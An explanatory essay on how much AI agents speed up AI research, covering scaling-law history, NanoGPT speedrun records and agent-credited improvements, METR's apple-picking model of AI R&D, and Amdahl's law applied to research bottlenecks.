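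### Scaling laws began with a new question

Research on scaling laws is a better example for people who think competitions leave out what matters. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how a language model's error falls as the model, its training text and the computing power grow. This let them ask how a lab should divide additional computing power between a bigger model and more text.

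Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text. A lab with 100 times as much computing power could make the model 100 times as large, train it on 100 times as much text, or do anything in between. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using more of the increase to enlarge the model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by 10 times each in this example. Labs call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model Hoffmann's team trained.

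Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from the first rule to the second gave a 3.7x gain at 2023 scale, more than everything else in their total except the Transformer. The figure assumes that labs followed the first rule and then the second, which is uncertain for many models.

An ordinary competition would not have produced this advance. If the host fixes the model or the text, entrants no longer have that choice to make, and a leaderboard that ranks single models cannot score a rule for planning the next one. The researchers had to train many models that were never meant to perform well and study the pattern in their results.

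But the first rule's mistake was one that skilled engineers look for. Later researchers traced it to experiments on models that were too small, an incomplete count of parameters, and a learning-rate warm-up that was the same length for every model. Although the question was new, answering it correctly took careful tuning.

Small competitions can also hide the value of ideas that help mainly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an idea may bring only a small improvement in a small experiment, or even make results worse. An agent that practises on small models would learn to reject it.

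### One metric, 77 records

In the NanoGPT speedrun, tuning and invention are judged by the same metric, training time. Entrants train a small language model on eight graphics processors until its error on held-out text falls below a fixed level, and the fastest program holds the record. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

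These are some of the changes:

| Change | Where it came from | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, a new optimizer | Invented during the speedrun | 21% (31.4 to 24.9 minutes) |
| FlexAttention, a faster way to program attention | A newly released software library | 30% |
| Skip connections from early layers to later ones | A 2015 design for computer vision | 8% (7.8 to 7.2 minutes) |
| Newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training | A routine upgrade | 8% |

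Skip connections pass the output of an early layer directly to a much later one, so the layers in between don't have to preserve it. Someone had to recognize that this design for images could also help with text. Adding it improved the leaderboard time by about as much as a software upgrade did. But Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note that later records kept building on it, and a single record's time doesn't measure that benefit.

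The same would be true if the speedrun became a training environment, as Bakouch (2026) suggests in *the era of (auto) research*. The agent would get a positive reward for beating the last record. This reward can encourage invention, but it equally encourages a routine upgrade that saves as much time, and routine upgrades are easier to find.

METR (2026) used Claude Code to sort all 77 speedrun records by depth and origin. Ideas that entrants imported directly from elsewhere produced a total speedup of 6.7x, ideas they adapted 3.0x, and ideas they invented 1.6x. Shallow and moderate changes together produced about 21x of the overall 31x speedup. An imported idea is routine only for the person importing it, so these results are weaker evidence for incremental progress than they appear. FlexAttention, for example, took sophisticated work to create but appears in the speedrun's records as an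 easy win.

Inventions also became more common over time. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Muon is the best counterexample to the view that contests only refine existing methods, because developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it.

The speedrun also has long stretches of small gains. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes, each estimated to have saved no more than four seconds. The ten machine learning changes saved roughly 19 seconds in total, and the six engineering changes saved roughly 9.

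### What agents have added to the speedrun

In 2025, AI agents had trouble even reproducing improvements that people had already made. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents each speedrun record in turn and asked them to reproduce the next one. The reasoning models of the time fell short of the human speedups even when given a detailed explanation of the code changes.

By April 2026, four official records were credited jointly to a person and an AI system. *Aster* (2026) reports that its agent cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, or 1.6%, mostly by using the processors' memory better. Two earlier AI systems had achieved cuts of 0.9% and 1.3%. The fourth system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug people had missed for months.

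These gains are much smaller than Muon's 21%, but Muon came early, when there was much more time left to save. METR found that the AI-credited records looked much like recent human ones, and that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) announced a better result from the company's own automated system. Wang (2026) reports that the time fell from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or about 3%.

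Prime Intellect has run larger experiments on a separate track of the speedrun, where entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the winner needs the fewest training steps. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The better one, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. The agents were very good at sweeps and at combining methods, but they relied on new ideas that people were publishing at the same time. In one phase where the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

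Prime Intellect's later *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. No model produced a fundamentally new method, and most found the same useful ideas. The best models stood out by repeating experiments with borderline results and retrying ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, which is mostly a matter of experimental taste.

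GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in the first experiment, when it could read what people had submitted, but only to 3,234 in the second, when it couldn't. The comparison isn't a fair test, because GPT-5.5 also had much less time in the second experiment, but the difference suggests how much an agent's record can depend on other people's ideas.

Agents' successes have not yet made public records fall noticeably faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined seven long-running series of improvements in algorithms, including the speedrun, a chess engine and a file-compression prize. None showed a clear acceleration, although reports of security flaws in software had risen sharply. One AI system cut the record for training a small image classifier by about 23%, but people had made jumps of that size before. METR finds the overall result puzzling and notes that AI labs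 may be keeping their own improvements secret, so the public records could understate what agents have done.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty of METR offer one explanation, comparing improving an algorithm to picking apples. An agent is like a cheap robot that quickly picks every apple it can reach, including ones people have missed, but can't reach the top of the tree. People are slower but can reach every apple.

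In the model, the fraction of apples left on the tree is:

remaining = λ · exp(−rₕxₕ − rₐxₐ) + (1 − λ) · exp(−rₕxₕ)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, xₕ and xₐ are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and rₕ and rₐ are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

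Suppose agents can reach half of the apples (λ = 0.5) and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (rₐ = 1, rₕ = 0.1). After one unit of spending, agents alone leave 68% of the apples and people alone leave 90%. After ten units, people leave 37%, while agents still leave the 50% they can't reach.

The best plan is to use agents first and then switch to people. With these numbers, the switch should come after about 2.2 units. Spending the other 7.8 on people leaves 25% of the apples, which is better than either could do alone.

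A new generation of agents therefore brings a jump in progress, and then progress returns to the human pace. Running the same agent for twice as long doesn't produce twice the improvement. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional would in about a week, although elsewhere in the article they say around a month.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tuned a small language model's training code by hand, then had an agent look for further improvements. In two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by roughly 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements but said they weren't groundbreaking.

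The model can fit almost any result after the fact, which weakens it as an explanation. It defines a low apple as one that an agent can pick, so any apple that agents fail to find counts as high. It also leaves out how new human ideas create low apples. Muon, for example, gives agents many more settings to tune. Finally, the model omits the scarcity of computing power for experiments, which may limit progress more than the supply of ideas does.

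The range of improvements that agents can find is also growing fast. In Prime Intellect's later experiment, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record, while Fable 5 closed 82%. Some of that difference may come from Fable 5's newer training data, but if agents keep improving at a similar rate, overall progress could look smooth and fast even though each agent runs out of improvements it can find.

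### How much does it help to speed up one part of the work?

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the effect of making part of a job faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 32 hours of a 40-hour project are routine, p = 0.8. If agents do the routine part 100 times as fast, it takes about 20 minutes. The other 8 hours are unchanged, so the project takes 8.32 hours and is about 4.8 times as fast. If p = 0.95, the speedup is about 16.8 times. Even infinitely fast agents could only raise these speedups to 5 and 20 times.

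The result depends heavily on p, and nobody has a good estimate of p for a frontier lab. The formula also assumes that the parts are done one after another and that the rest of the work takes as long as before. But at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once agents were writing more code. If checking the agents' work added 4 hours to the project above, it would take 12.32 hours and the speedup would fall to 3.2.

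Anthropic responds to people who stress the bottleneck by saying that researchers can move their time to the work that remains. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, each researcher could direct far more work than before. That is true, but Amdahl's law already includes much of this benefit. A researcher who finishes a project in 8.32 hours and then starts the next completes 4.8 projects in a 40-hour week, which matches the 4.8-fold speedup already calculated with Amdahl's law.

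To gain more than that, researchers have to change how they work. If they have enough computing power, they could run many experiments that each take little work, instead of carefully choosing one. Or they could spend 16 hours instead of 8 deciding what to do for each project. They would then finish only about 2.5 projects a week, so this would be worthwhile if the projects were roughly twice as valuable.

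Iyer concludes that research taste is the weak link, because AI contributes least to it. That could be right without casting doubt on the skills that agents learn from competitions, because a bottleneck depends on the whole process and not only on how skilled the agents are. Suppose training makes agents ten times better again at the routine 80%, so that s rises from 100 to 1,000. The overall speedup only goes from 4.8 to just under 5.0, so the lab's researchers would finish their projects barely any sooner even though the agents had become far more capable.
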